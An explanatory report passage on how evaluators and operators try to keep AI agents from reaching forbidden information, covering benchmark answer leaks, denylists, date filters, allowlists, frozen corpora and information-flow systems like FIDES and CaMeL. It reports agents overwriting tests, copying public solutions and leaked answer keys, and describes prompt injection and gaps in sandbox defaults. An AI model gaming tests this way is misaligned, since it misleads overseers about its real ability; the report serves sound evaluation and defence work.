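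A later audit suggests a similar frequency. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Stein, Brown and colleagues report that the agent used a public solution or overwrote the tests in 16 of the 464 successful Cybench runs they examined (3.4%).

Lookups were far more common when Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, added web search to an existing hacking agent and ran it on NYU CTF Bench, another collection of old competition tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to use existing solutions, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag directly. Some of the improvement may be legitimate, since human competitors also search for techniques. The setup encouraged lookups, because the agent began every task with a web search.

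In one run, the agent got the flag from a software package that was made for the benchmark and contained all the flags. An evaluator could block that package after reading the log, but blocking the whole service that distributes it would also block ordinary software.

### Blocking the benchmark's name

A filter can check for words instead of addresses, or for both, as in *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026). Its fetch tool blocks known hosts of benchmark data and any address that contains a benchmark's name. Its search tool applies the same rules to the agent's queries and to the results.

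They tested five openly available agents on BrowseComp with and without these protections. They counted a run as leaking only if the agent had requested something related to a benchmark and a language model judged that the returned text closely matched the question.

| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs, without and with protection | Overall score, without and with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
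| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8%, 51.9% | 71.3%, 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0%, 76.2% | 64.2%, 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9%, 75.4% | 70.2%, 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1%, 62.2% | 68.6%, 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6%, 46.5% | 63.4%, 58.3% |

For three of the agents, the overall score fell by less than a point, much as it did for Opus 4.6. But Agents-A1 lost 5.1 points, and with protection its gap behind Apodex-mini grew from less than a point to almost six. A leak that barely changes one agent's score can therefore still distort its comparison with another agent.

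These drops can't be attributed to the filter alone, because Pang and colleagues also restricted the agents' access to local files. They write that their protections "virtually eliminate" leaks, but they don't report how many remained.

One agent found the answer to a BrowseComp question in a GitHub discussion whose title named the benchmark and said that the official answer might be wrong. Few evaluators would have thought to list that page, but a filter for "browsecomp" would block it. The same filter would block a copy of the benchmark under any Hugging Face account, provided the uploader kept the name.

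Other leaks don't depend on the name. One agent found a BrowseComp question, with an answer, in the data file of a different benchmark called DeepHalluBench. Others found answers in research papers that used a question as a worked example. Another agent searched for a question's exact wording, and a search snippet contained the answer. Its query didn't mention BrowseComp, so a filter on queries alone would have let it through. (That agent had already found the same answer in independent sources.)

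Medical benchmarks pose a further problem because many of their questions come from real exams. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that abandoned its own reasoning after finding an answer on Chegg, a homework site. Someone who posts an exam question there has no reason to mention a benchmark that later reused it.

Some benchmark makers add a canary string, a unique code meant to mark every copy of their data. A filter could look for this code instead of the name. But Han and colleagues found that people who republished GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam had sometimes removed the code.

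Short names also cause overblocking. Humanity's Last Exam is often called HLE, and a filter that matched those letters anywhere would also block pages containing "athlete" or "phlebitis". Matching only the whole word would fix this, but an agent whose real task is to study benchmarks would still lose pages it needs.

An evaluator can also filter pages by matching the wording of the questions, as Han and colleagues recommend. This catches a word-for-word copy whatever its address or title, but misses a translation or paraphrase. The method suits a benchmark because the evaluator has the full text of every question. An operator worried about a laboratory procedure can match only the documents it already knows, and the procedure may not have a name to filter by.

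New copies of the answers keep appearing, partly because of the testing itself. Han and colleagues warned in 2025 that publishing an agent's search logs could spread a benchmark's answers further. In 2026, Pang and colleagues found agents reading answers in the published logs of earlier agents.

### Limiting search by date

An answer key can't be on the web before someone writes it, so a date limit on search results seems to remove the need to find and block every copy. Researchers rely on date limits when they test forecasting. They ask a model to predict events that have already happened, and try to hide everything published after the question opened.

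In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether date filters keep later information out of search results. For each of 393 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, they collected about 100 pages using Google's date filter and again using DuckDuckGo's. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about later events.

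With Google, at least one page contained a major leak for 71% of questions and directly revealed the answer for 41%. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. The language model's ratings matched human reviewers' ratings about three-quarters of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. The percentages are therefore approximate, but they are still far too high for the filter to be reliable.

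The information got through in several ways:

- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023.
- **Related articles.** An article from 2016 was harmless, but a box beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave its last update as 2020 reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which suggested that none had broken out by 2024.

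Leaks also built up over time. About 46% of the pages that Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

El Lahib and colleagues measured how leaks affect forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. On 93 yes-or-no questions, a model scored 0.242 with leak-free pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. That gap overstates the usual effect, because they chose questions with a known leak and gave the model only the leaking pages. An ordinary search would return a few leaking pages among dozens of harmless ones.

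Removing every leaking page wouldn't be enough, because the search engine's ranking can also reveal information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. The top results were about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with it only after the attack on Israel in 2023. A similar search for "June 18" returned ordinary results about the date. The pages about the Middle East might all be old, but ranking them at the top would hint at the later attack.

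A date limit can still change what an agent produces. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) removed half or three-quarters of the words from summaries of scientific breakthroughs and asked agents to restore them. The agents could search Google with a cutoff set three years before publication, on the publication date, or three years after it. The cutoff affected how closely their text matched the original, but it mattered less for more capable models. When a search returned little of use, the agents relied on the model's existing knowledge. Xian and colleagues didn't check whether the results predated the cutoff, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the date limit kept out.

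El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching stored copies of the web from before the cutoff. BrowseComp-Plus similarly gives agents a fixed document library, according to *LiveBrowseComp* (2026).

### Which filter stops which leak

The table covers the case where the search and fetch tools both apply each filter and the date limit is the day before the benchmark's release.

| Where the answer appears | List of sites | Benchmark's name | Question's wording | Date limit |
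|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset page on a listed site | Stops it | Stops it if the page has the name | Stops it | Stops it if the date is right |
| New copy on an unlisted site | Misses it | Stops it if the copy has the name | Stops it | Stops it if the date is right |
| Old exam question on an unlisted homework site | Misses it | Usually misses it | Stops it | Misses it |
| Translation on an unlisted site | Misses it | Stops it if the page has the name | Misses it | Stops it if the date is right |
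| Old page with a later update | Misses it unless listed | Stops it if the update has the name | Stops it if the update quotes the question | Often misses it |
| Software package installed through the shell | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Han and colleagues recommend combining several filters, which covers more of these cases. They also advise evaluators to read the transcripts afterwards, as Anthropic and CAISI did. An evaluator who finds a leak can mark the answer wrong or rerun the question. An operator has no equivalent remedy if an agent has read a dangerous procedure and passed it on before anyone checks the transcript.

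## Do allowlists and frozen copies of the web do better?

If an operator forgets to put a site on a denylist, the agent can open it and may learn a forbidden fact. With an allowlist, the agent can't open a forgotten site, so the omission may hurt its work instead. The operator also no longer has to search for copies of forbidden material.

An allowlist refuses access unless a rule grants it, a principle security engineers have called "fail-safe defaults" since the 1970s. One argument for it is that people notice wrong refusals sooner than wrongly granted access. Someone who can't get access they need usually complains, and an administrator fixes the rule. Access granted by mistake can last for years because nobody complains about it.

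If an agent can't open a page, it may finish the task with a worse source without reporting the problem, and its user may never find out.

Marcus Ranum, who wrote an early firewall product, attacked the practice of listing what to block in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), calling it "Enumerating Badness". A typical antivirus program of the time recognized more than 75,000 viruses, and the list was growing by hundreds a month. Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs, so allowing only those would have been far less work.

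Executives told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for such a list. Ranum answered that a technology chief who can't draw one up doesn't know what the company's technology is doing. This reply is fair for a company's software but weaker for an agent's reading. A programming agent may need only a few dozen sites, but open-ended research has no fixed list of sites. Ranum also assumed that each program is either good or bad, whereas a website can hold both a page the agent needs and a page the operator wants to hide.

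### What agent products permit

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has no internet access by default when it works in OpenAI's cloud. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts first download what a project needs, and the agent then works offline. Users who turn access on can permit every domain, write their own allowlist, or start with "Common dependencies", a list of 71 domains that includes github.com, google.com, azure.com and sourceforge.net. They can also limit the agent to request types that normally only read data. This makes it harder to send data out, but the agent can still read anything on a permitted domain.

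The cloud version of Claude Code applies an allowlist by default. Anthropic's list includes code hosts, cloud services and the registries that distribute software packages. Some entries use wildcards. For example, `*.amazonaws.com` permits every subdomain of amazonaws.com, which Amazon's cloud business uses for its customers.

On a user's own machine, Claude Code's sandbox asks the user about each new domain, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. An administrator can make it refuse unlisted domains without asking. Anthropic warns that people who repeatedly approve requests may stop paying attention to them. Users who build an allowlist by answering prompts may therefore add domains without considering them carefully.

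Docker's *Policies* describes three settings for its agent sandboxes. "Open" permits all traffic, and "Balanced" permits a ready-made list of AI providers, code hosts, package services and cloud services. "Locked Down" blocks everything the user hasn't allowed, including connections to the company that runs the agent's model.

When its own staff run Codex, OpenAI (2026) permits expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Leaving a useful site off the list does less harm under this system, because the agent can get it added during the task. But a second AI model can grant some of these approvals. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, that model's default policy is to check for data theft, attempts to find passwords, weakened security and destructive actions. An operator who wants to hide a fact from the agent would need to add a rule about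 that.

Some defaults in these products are less safe than the allowlist itself. Claude Code normally shows a warning and runs commands without its local sandbox if the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing. When a user turns on network access for Codex's local version, commands can reach any site unless the network policy is also turned on. Both companies offer stricter settings, but the operator has to know about them.

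These allowlists also don't apply to the search tool. By default, the local version of Codex blocks network access for commands but still lets the agent search an index of the web that OpenAI maintains. An agent can therefore learn a great deal from the web even with its network access "off".

### An allowlist inside the search tool

In August 2026, AWS added site filters to the search tool in AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to AWS's *Domain and publish date filters for Web Search on AgentCore*, an administrator can set an allowlist and a denylist, and the agent can send its own allowlist and denylist with each search. Each list can hold up to 100 domains.

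If both sides supply an allowlist, the search covers only the domains that appear in both. It then excludes any domain on either denylist:

permitted domains = (administrator's allowlist ∩ agent's allowlist) − (administrator's denylist ∪ agent's denylist)

If the administrator permits sec.gov and investor.gov, and the agent requests sec.gov and a blog, the search covers only sec.gov. The agent can narrow the administrator's list but not widen it. The tool also discards any result whose domain it can't identify, which follows the fail-safe principle.

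This allowlist excludes mirrors and relays at unlisted addresses, but its omissions can go unnoticed because the tool drops the blog from the agent's request without an error.

AWS distinguishes between a list that the tool enforces and one that the agent is only instructed to use. In one AWS example, a company serves 200 customers through a single search tool and puts each customer's permitted sites in the agent's instructions. AWS warns that this depends on the agent obeying them. The tool enforces the administrator's list regardless of what the agent does.

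### Permitted sites with other people's content

An allowlist names domains, but the owner of a domain often didn't write what is on it. Anyone can publish on a code host, and a cloud storage service holds files from many unrelated customers. Docker warns that allowing github.com allows all the content there, including anything other people have uploaded.

An agent can use a permitted relay to read pages from sites that aren't on the allowlist, and a permitted search engine will show it at least snippets from them. The number of entries on an allowlist is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent can read.

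Suppose each permitted site has an independent 1% chance of carrying a forbidden fact. With 20 sites, the chance that none carries it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With 71 sites, the length of OpenAI's list, it is about 49%. If one of the 20 sites is replaced with a huge host that has a 90% chance of carrying the fact, the chance that the fact is out of reach falls from 82% to about 8%. An operator would gain more by removing that host than by checking the other 19 sites.

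The table applies a real default list, Codex's 71 domains, to the leaks described in the previous section. This gives a rough estimate of what such a list would stop, assuming it covers every tool the agent has.

| Where agents found an answer | Would the list have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Copy of a benchmark on Hugging Face | Yes |
| Exam question on the homework site Chegg | Yes |
| GitHub discussion of a benchmark question | No |
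| Newer version of the software the agent was fixing | Probably not |
| Software package containing a benchmark's answers | Probably not |
| Configuration file left in the test environment | No |

OpenAI designed the list for programming, not for hiding test answers, so these gaps aren't a fault in it. But they show that an allowlist is hard to use for a programming test, because the answers tend to be on the same code hosts and package registries the agent needs.

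Official sites can have the same problem. AWS's sample allowlist for a healthcare customer includes PubMed. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an agent found leaked answers to most of its PubMedQA questions there. An operator can trust the people who run a database without knowing what every paper in it contains.

Allowlists would work better if they permitted units smaller than a domain. In Claude Code's cloud version, a GitHub proxy allows requests to GitHub's programming interface only for the repositories (project folders) that the user has attached to the session. It blocks downloads of the full source code of any other repository, even a public one. But individual files from public repositories come from a separate domain, which is also on Anthropic's default allowlist, so the agent can still read them. Connectors, which link the agent to outside services, don't go through the allowlist.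 An operator who wants to restrict what the agent learns has to turn off the connectors the agent doesn't need.

### Replacing the web with a fixed collection

An operator can also disconnect the agent from the web and give it a frozen corpus, a fixed collection of stored pages, to search instead. A search company's index isn't frozen, because the company keeps adding and updating pages. Its customers also can't inspect the whole index before using it.

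*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a frozen corpus for BrowseComp, the OpenAI benchmark from the previous section, mainly to make comparisons between agents fair. Live search results change from day to day, so two agents tested a month apart may not have had access to the same evidence.

The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each of the 1,266 questions with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. It failed to provide evidence for 124 questions. For another 137, the researchers couldn't download at least one of the pages. Fourteen students then checked the remaining 1,005, marking the passages that justified each clue and searching for evidence where it was missing. This took more than 400 hours, and 830 questions passed.

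A collection of only the right pages would make the test too easy, so the researchers split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for those and added the results as distractions. The finished corpus has 100,195 documents.

Chen and colleagues tested agents with several search tools. BM25, the basic one, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a newer one, uses a language model to compare meanings, so it can match a query to a page that uses different words.

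| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |

These scores show that an agent can do hard research without using the live web. GPT-5 scored higher with the better search tool on the frozen corpus than with Google's live search, where it scored 59.9%. The models are from 2025, so the scores don't measure what current agents can do.

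However, that comparison favours the corpus. The researchers made sure it contained the evidence for every question and dropped the questions for which they couldn't find any. An operator who assembles a collection for future work can't do this, because they don't know the questions yet.

No corpus can control what a model already knows. The first column shows that GPT-5 answered about a quarter of the questions without searching, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it and o3 may have seen BrowseComp in training.

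### What the agent loses

The most obvious drawback of a frozen copy of the web is that it lacks current information. In *Launching External Web Access for Web Search on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), AWS gives sports scores, live prices and newly released documentation as reasons to let an agent fetch current pages, and a frozen copy can't supply any of them. For a forecasting test, this is an advantage, because a page copied before a certain date can't contain later updates.

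A small collection also supports fewer questions. About a third of BrowseComp's questions are missing from BrowseComp-Plus, mostly because the researchers couldn't find, download or confirm the evidence. Other researchers later added 30,206 documents to the corpus, according to *RIVO* (2026), so that each question they kept had a verified chain of evidence leading to its answer.

*CORE* (2026) reports tests on a collection of 553 million documents, about 5,500 times as many as in BrowseComp-Plus. Finding the right document becomes harder at that size. With GPT-5.4 as the agent's model, CORE's search method beat a rival method by 3.5 percentage points on BrowseComp-Plus and by 12.3 points on the largest collection.

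The agent's environment is also less realistic. BrowseComp-Plus contains only text, with no interactive pages or video. In the main tests, each search returned only the beginnings of five documents. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Testing whether an agent will fill in a form correctly, or obey a hostile instruction on a changing website, requires something closer to the real web.

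### Checking the collection before use

A frozen corpus has a large advantage over allowlists and denylists because the operator can search it for forbidden content before the agent sees it, and any document the operator removes stays out. Nobody can do this for the live web, where a new copy may appear an hour after the search.

A frozen page can still contain a leaked answer. The distracting documents in BrowseComp-Plus, for example, came from ordinary Google searches, which could have returned such pages. But anyone with the corpus can check for leaks by searching it for the wording of all 830 questions.

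A larger frozen collection comes closer to the breadth of the web but is harder to inspect. BrowseComp-Plus contains about 519 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly 35,000 hours to read it, so a program would have to do most of the checking. If the program wrongly flagged one harmless document in every thousand, the operator would have about 100 to review. In a collection of 553 million documents, the same error rate would produce 553,000. The operator could delete them all unread, but that would increase overblocking.

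As on the live web, a search for exact words misses paraphrases. Chen and colleagues found this when they marked which documents contained an answer. Some documents gave a date in another format or worded the answer differently, and others only implied it. For example, if a question asks how many papers someone has published, a web page listing all seven gives the answer even if the number 7 never appears.

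Their search tests give an idea of how much a word search can miss. They used each full question as a query and looked at the first 1,000 results, about 1% of the corpus. BM25, a word search, found only 17% of the documents that contained the answer, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B found 84%. BrowseComp's questions are deliberately indirect, so an operator who knows the forbidden fact should do better with either tool. But an operator who searches only for matching words could easily approve a collection containing forbidden documents that the better tool would have found.

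Translation causes similar trouble. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) reports tests on versions of BrowseComp-Plus with translated evidence. An agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the Qwen search tool scored 64.7% on the original corpus, but 48.8% and 42.3% on two translated versions. Translation would probably make forbidden passages harder for an operator to find too. It would also partly protect those passages from the agent, but the agent only has to find one that the operator missed.

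As a final check, the operator can also ask the agent the forbidden questions while it has access to the corpus, and read the documents it retrieves. This can catch implied answers that no list of words would match. A clean result applies only to the model and search tool tested, so the operator would have to repeat the check after changing either one. A better search tool, for example, can find answers that a weaker one missed in the same documents.

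## Can information-flow control do what a denylist cannot?

Denylists and allowlists decide what an agent may read by where the text is stored. Information-flow control labels the data itself. If a program reads a file labelled "restricted" and writes a summary of it, the summary gets the same label, whatever its wording and wherever the program saves it. Information-flow control can therefore block mirrors and paraphrases only if the label carries over to them, which usually can't happen on the public web.

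### Rules for reading and rules for copying

The idea of information-flow control dates from the 1970s, when many people shared one computer and some weren't supposed to see each other's data. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program needs the data to do its job, so the customer can't deny it access. The customer wants to stop the program from passing the data to the program's owner, which Lampson called the confinement problem.

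The program could save the data in a file its owner can read, or hide a few bits of it in the bill. It could also signal to another program running at the same time by varying how heavily it uses the computer. Lampson called this last method a covert channel, because the computer's load isn't meant for sending information.

Lampson also gave the rule that if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the customer must confine that one too. Otherwise the second program could pass on any information it received from the first.

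Confinement stops a program from leaking data, whereas an evaluator wants to stop an answer from reaching an agent. To apply Lampson's rule to a published answer, the evaluator would have to confine everyone who had already read it.

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, wrote a rule that is closer to the evaluator's aim. They based it on military secrecy, where people have clearances and documents have classifications. A running program S may have access to a file O only if

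clearance(S) ≥ classification(O) and categories(S) ⊇ categories(O)

The second condition covers "need to know". If a file belongs to a project, the program must have permission for that project as well as a high enough clearance. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system stays secure if it starts out secure, grants new access only under this rule and doesn't change anyone's clearance or any file's classification.

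They also noticed that a program with a secret clearance could read a secret file and add some of its text to an unclassified one. A program with no clearance could then open that file without breaking the reading rule, because the file would still be labeled unclassified.

Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) set out a general rule for copying information. Denning objected that most access controls of the time governed immediate access to an object but not where the information could go next, a limitation that denylists share.

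In Denning's model, every object has a security class. A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B is the class of anything computed from both. If a program computes a value from objects a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, the flow is secure only if

class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b)

Suppose a program combines a medical record with a financial one. The result belongs to the class {medical, financial}, so the program may store it only in an object whose class includes both. The label doesn't depend on how the program processes the records, so a word-for-word copy of the medical record, a translation and a one-line summary all keep the medical label. The classes form a lattice, which here means that any two of them have a single lowest class into which both may flow.

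Information can also flow without being copied. Denning's example is a program that sets b to 0 only if a is 0. If b started at some other value, anyone who sees b afterwards knows whether a was 0, even if the program never changed b. Denning called this an implicit flow. An agent could cause one by reading a restricted file and then emailing Alice or Bob depending on what the file says, which would reveal something about the file even if the email were blank.

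In *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, Denning and Denning applied the lattice to Lampson's problem. Their method checks a program's code before it runs and can prove that the program's public results don't depend on its confidential input.

### A definition of not finding out

Denning's rule applies to each operation a program performs. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the result such rules are supposed to achieve. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

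Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let purge(w, G) be the same sequence without the commands from group G. Let view(u, w) be what user u sees after w. Group G doesn't interfere with group H if, for every w and every user u in H,

view(u, w) = view(u, purge(w, G))

A more recent version compares data instead of commands. In the notation of Chong, in *Language-Based Security*, σ₁ =Low σ₂ means that two states of the computer have the same public data, though their secret data may differ. A program is noninterfering if, whenever it starts from two such states and finishes in σ₁′ and σ₂′,

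σ₁ =Low σ₂ ⇒ σ₁′ =Low σ₂′

An evaluator could turn this into a test by building two environments that are identical except that the restricted page gives the answer as 1912 in one and 1921 in the other, then running the agent in both. If its answers differ in a way that chance can't explain, information from the page is reaching the agent. Unlike a connection log, this test would also detect an answer that came from a cached copy of the page. Seiden and colleagues' canary tokens worked similarly.

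From the start, Goguen and Meseguer excluded the problem of someone inferring a secret from information they are allowed to have. The next section covers this.

### How labels spread through an agent

A language model generates each response from its context, the text it has received so far, and any part of that text may have influenced the response. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the cautious rule that each response gets the combined label of everything in the context. Once an agent has read one restricted page, everything it writes afterwards is restricted, including its search queries and its notes to other agents.

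These labels soon become very strict. Suppose a label lists the people who may read a document. If an agent reads one document that Ana, Ben and Carl may read and another that Ben, Carl and Dee may read, only Ben and Carl may read what it writes next. If it then reads a third document that only Ana and Dee may read, nobody may read its output.

A security scheme from 1969 had a similar problem. It raised the label of any file a user opened to the highest level among the user's open files. If someone writing a secret report checked a spelling in an unclassified dictionary, the scheme relabeled the dictionary as secret.

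This is now called label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated systems with different numbers, kinds and arrangements of agents. Some arrangements remained more useful than others, but better design alone couldn't fully prevent the loss of usefulness. They conclude that these systems also need declassification, a safe way to lower a label.

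*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) describes how declassification can fit into a strict policy. Information can't go directly from a top-secret area to a confidential one, but it can go through a trusted "downgrader". For an agent, the downgrader could be a person who reads each summary before releasing it. That person has to judge whether the summary gives away the restricted fact, which can't be determined from labels.

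### FIDES and CaMeL

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that limits label creep by keeping some text out of the main model's context. It is mainly meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or an email. FIDES labels data by whether it is trusted and by who may read it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add the meeting to a calendar. An outsider may have written the emails, so FIDES treats their text as untrusted:

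1. The agent calls the email tool. FIDES stores the untrusted text in memory and gives the main model only a name for it, such as `#read_emails_0`.
2. The main model asks a second language model, which has no tools, whether the emails contain a meeting request. The second model can answer only yes or no.
3. The main model reads that answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the meeting's details. FIDES stores these under another name, without showing them to the main model.
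5. The main model asks the calendar tool to create an event with the stored details. Ordinary code checks the labels against the operator's policy before the tool runs.

A malicious email could still cause a wrong calendar entry, but it couldn't make the main model send someone a password, because that model never reads the email.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. The table gives their results with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They left out the yes-or-no restriction because most of the tasks didn't need it.

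| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Task completion was measured in runs without an attack, and the attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged the benchmark had scored wrongly. The policy checks stopped every attack on both agents, but they made the ordinary agent far less useful outside the travel tasks. With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent. The lead grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger model that was better at working with stored text it couldn't see.

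The zeros depend on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues knew in advance which fields the benchmark's attacks would use, and they marked all of those fields as untrusted. An operator can get similar protection on the open web by marking all of it as untrusted. The agent can still read the pages, and the label only limits what it does afterwards.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues also introduced in 2025, separates the plan from the data more strictly. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model writes the whole plan from the user's request, and another reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. A program called an interpreter carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks the policy before every tool call. If a malicious email changes a recipient's address, the interpreter can refuse to send the message. CaMeL stopped nearly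 all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed a comparable share of tasks.

Neither CaMeL nor FIDES achieves noninterference. CaMeL writes its plans in a limited form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that features such as error handling prevent strong guarantees about information flow. FIDES blocks forbidden direct flows of data, but an observer could still learn something from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive, because once an agent had used a tool that might read secret data, it could no longer use any tool with publicly visible effects.

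### Protection against a different danger

FIDES has two main policies. Untrusted text must not lead to an important action, such as a bank transfer, and the agent must not send information to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. Neither policy limits what the agent may learn.

Costa and colleagues treat the results of a public web search as public and untrusted. An agent that finds a test answer on the web can therefore read it and report it to the user, because FIDES doesn't check replies to the user. The untrusted label might stop an agent that has read a dangerous procedure from ordering the materials, but it would do the same after the agent had read a cooking blog, because all web results carry that label.

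FIDES could in principle hide restricted text from the main model, so the model could forward a document without reading it. In the tests, however, FIDES hid text only if it was untrusted, not if it was confidential. The main model can also request stored text. A yes-or-no answer is a safe way to handle a malicious email, since one word can't carry a set of instructions, but it can reveal a whole secret, such as whether a drug trial failed.

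The 2026 systems mostly have the same aims. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes the general goal as preventing untrusted data from gaining unauthorized influence over what an agent does. For example, NeuroTaint, introduced in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), tries to follow that influence through the model itself, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources have affected the details of a sensitive tool call.

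*Sightline* (2026) presents a method for reducing label creep, which estimates which inputs a model actually used for a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. With a small open model on AgentDojo, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the policy on untrusted data. It had a miss rate of 3.9% per episode, where a miss means dropping a label that should have stayed. That may be acceptable for most purposes, but if the aim is to hide one fact from an agent that runs many times, the chance of at least one miss grows with each run. If each run had an independent 3.9% chance of a miss, the chance of at least one in 20 runs would be about 55%.

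*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information an output carries from each source. This would suit a long report that contains almost no information from a restricted file, but it would work badly for a test answer, which may be a single word.

Many of these methods also make agents slower. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that some run the model several times to find out what affected its output, which makes them impractical for agents that need to respond quickly.

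### An unlabelled copy of a labelled page

Suppose an agent has to answer a test question about what year a small museum opened. The answer, 1912, is on the museum's history page. The evaluator labels that page "restricted" and gives the agent only public clearance.

When the agent asks for the page, the system compares the agent's clearance with the page's label and refuses. If another agent with a higher clearance has saved a summary of the page in a shared folder, the system refuses access to that too, because the summary inherited the page's label. A denylist containing the museum's address would have let the agent open the summary.

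The agent then searches the web and finds a local history blog that copied the museum's page years ago. Denning's rule would have required the copy to carry a label, but it has none because the blogger made it on a computer that the evaluator doesn't control. The system therefore has to decide how to treat unlabelled text.

| What the agent asks for | If unlabelled text counts as public | If unlabelled text counts as restricted |
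|---|---|---|
| The museum's page, labelled restricted | Refused | Refused |
| The blog's copy, unlabelled | Allowed | Refused |
| An unrelated page, unlabelled | Allowed | Refused |
| A page the evaluator has labelled public | Allowed | Allowed |

If unlabelled text counts as public, the agent reads the blog and answers 1912, so the system leaks as a denylist would. If unlabelled text counts as restricted, the agent can read only what someone has already approved, so the system works as an allowlist and has the same drawbacks for open-ended research.

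The leaking version still satisfies noninterference, which compares two environments that differ only in restricted data. The blog counts as public, so it must give 1912 as the opening year in both, even if the museum's page gives 1921 in one of them. The agent reads the blog and gives the same answer both times, so the restricted page has no influence on the answer, as noninterference requires. The agent still learns when the museum opened, which the evaluator wanted to prevent, because noninterference protects only the labeled data and not the fact it contains.

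Labels work better against prompt injection than for keeping an agent away from restricted information. An operator can mark the whole web as untrusted and still have a useful research agent, but marking the whole web as restricted leaves the agent with nothing to read.

If the operator cares only about what users find out, the agent could read unlabelled text freely while a downgrader checks everything it sends out. This wouldn't help the evaluator, because the agent would already have the answer when it wrote its reply.

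### Labelling text by what it says

A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, could read the blog and label it "restricted" because it gives the museum's opening year. The system would then no longer need a single default for all unlabelled text. Unlike a denylist, a classifier can also catch a copy at an address nobody knew about.

But it has to recognize the fact in every form. One page might say that the museum opened two years before the First World War, another that it celebrated its centenary in 2012, and a third might give the year in Welsh. The term and date filters described earlier would miss some of these.

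Nobody appears to have published a classifier's error rates on the same restricted facts in their original wording, in paraphrase and in translation, which would be the most useful measurement. Chen and colleagues' search tests suggest that a classifier working by meaning would miss far fewer paraphrases than a list of words, but would still miss some. Scores were lower on translated versions of their corpus, which suggests that translation would cause errors too, although part of the drop may come from the agent's trouble using the translated pages. A classifier may also misjudge pages that only hint at a fact, since the language model that El Lahib and colleagues used sometimes disagreed with human reviewers about how much a page revealed.

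A classifier that misses a few pages fails like an incomplete denylist, because the agent needs only one copy. Its advantage over a denylist is that one improvement can help with every copy, including future ones. But a classifier that handles Welsh poorly may miss every Welsh page.

False alarms also matter. If the classifier flags 1% of harmless pages as restricted and the system withholds them, an agent that needs 100 pages loses about one. False alarms do more harm if the agent may read restricted text and the label then spreads to everything it writes. About 63% of runs that read 100 harmless pages would include at least one false alarm, which would limit what the agent could send for the rest of the run.

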